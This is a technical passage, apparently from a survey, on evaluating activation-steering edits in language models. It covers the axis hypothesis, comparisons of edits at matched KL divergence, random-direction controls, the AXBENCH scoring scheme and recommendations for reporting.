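Gao and colleagues represent the difference between a text's current representation and one that expresses the target concept as a sum of changes in many concepts. They call the direction of this difference the text's *axis*. When there are more concepts than dimensions, more than one sum gives the same difference. For example, if three concepts in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the difference (1, 1) could come from one unit of each of the first two or from 1.41 units of the third.

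A steering vector fitted on many texts usually points partly away from a given text's axis. According to the hypothesis, this sideways part can help the concept appear or hold it back, depending on which concepts make up the difference for that text. Gao and colleagues prove that the axis and the steering vector alone are not enough to reliably predict which will happen. The hypothesis is named after the axis, the plane of sideways directions around it, and the regions of that plane that help or hinder the concept.

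They tested the idea with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For each text, they estimated the axis by comparing the model's representation of the original prompt with that of a prompt that also asks for the concept. They then shrank the off-axis part of the steering vector in steps. In their main example, at layer 9 of Gemma, the concept needed stronger steering to appear as this part shrank, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. The text was most stable when they removed the off-axis part completely.

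The evidence for unpredictability is weaker. Texts with similar axes didn't need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear (correlation −0.034). That fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if the measure of the required strength were noisy. The trade-off between the concept and coherence matters more for judging edits, because an edit with few side effects may have little effect at all.

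### Comparing edits at the same effect

A fair comparison therefore requires edits that change the target concept by the same amount. For small edits, the log-odds of the target words change in proportion to the edit's strength, while the KL divergence on unrelated text grows with the square of the strength. Suppose one method raises the log-odds by 2 with a divergence of 0.04, and another raises them by 1 with a divergence of 0.015. Doubling the strength of the second edit to match the first would raise its divergence to about 0.06, which is higher than the first method's 0.04.

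Sadeghi and Becker instead fix the side effect and compare how far each direction moves the target. They try six strengths for each direction and measure the average KL divergence of the next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They then interpolate to estimate each direction's effect on the target at a fixed divergence. They warn that two edits with equal divergence on neutral text may still disrupt a specific task by different amounts.

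This setup also gives a better random control than matching only the number of directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions, and looked at questions where the models' wrong answers varied across repeated attempts. The difference in means raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction with the same divergence. It also corrected some wrong answers where the model had given the right answer in at least one other attempt (11%, 3% and 3%), but the random direction corrected about as many (6%, 6% and 9%). So the rise in "I don't know" answers depends on the direction, but the corrections may not.

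A single combined score can hide whether an edit is too weak or damages the rest of the output. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) rates steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. It chooses each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and tests it on the other half, so the strength isn't fitted to the test instructions. But a text that scores 1 for the concept and 2 for the rest gets the same combined score, 1.5, as one that scores 1 for following the instruction and 2 for the rest. The first is a weak edit with no visible side effects, and the second is a strong edit that damages the answer.

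A report on an edit should therefore state:

- The condition the edit satisfies, such as equal class means or a given probe score, with a check on whether nonlinear classifiers can still find the concept and whether the model's behaviour changes as intended.
- The metric, or the fact that the edit is the same under every fixed metric. Euclidean lengths also need a scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average variance of each number within a class was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in the Gemma model, so an edit that is large in one is negligible in the other.
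- The data used to fit the means, covariances or probes, the layers and tokens edited, and whether the later layers were frozen or refitted.
- The off-target effect at several matched levels of on-target effect, measured on the model's outputs and on texts that played no part in the fitting. The same figures for a random edit that changes the predictions on neutral text equally would show how much is due to the chosen direction. Matching by probe score isn't enough, because two edits can reach the same score and change the concept by different amounts.
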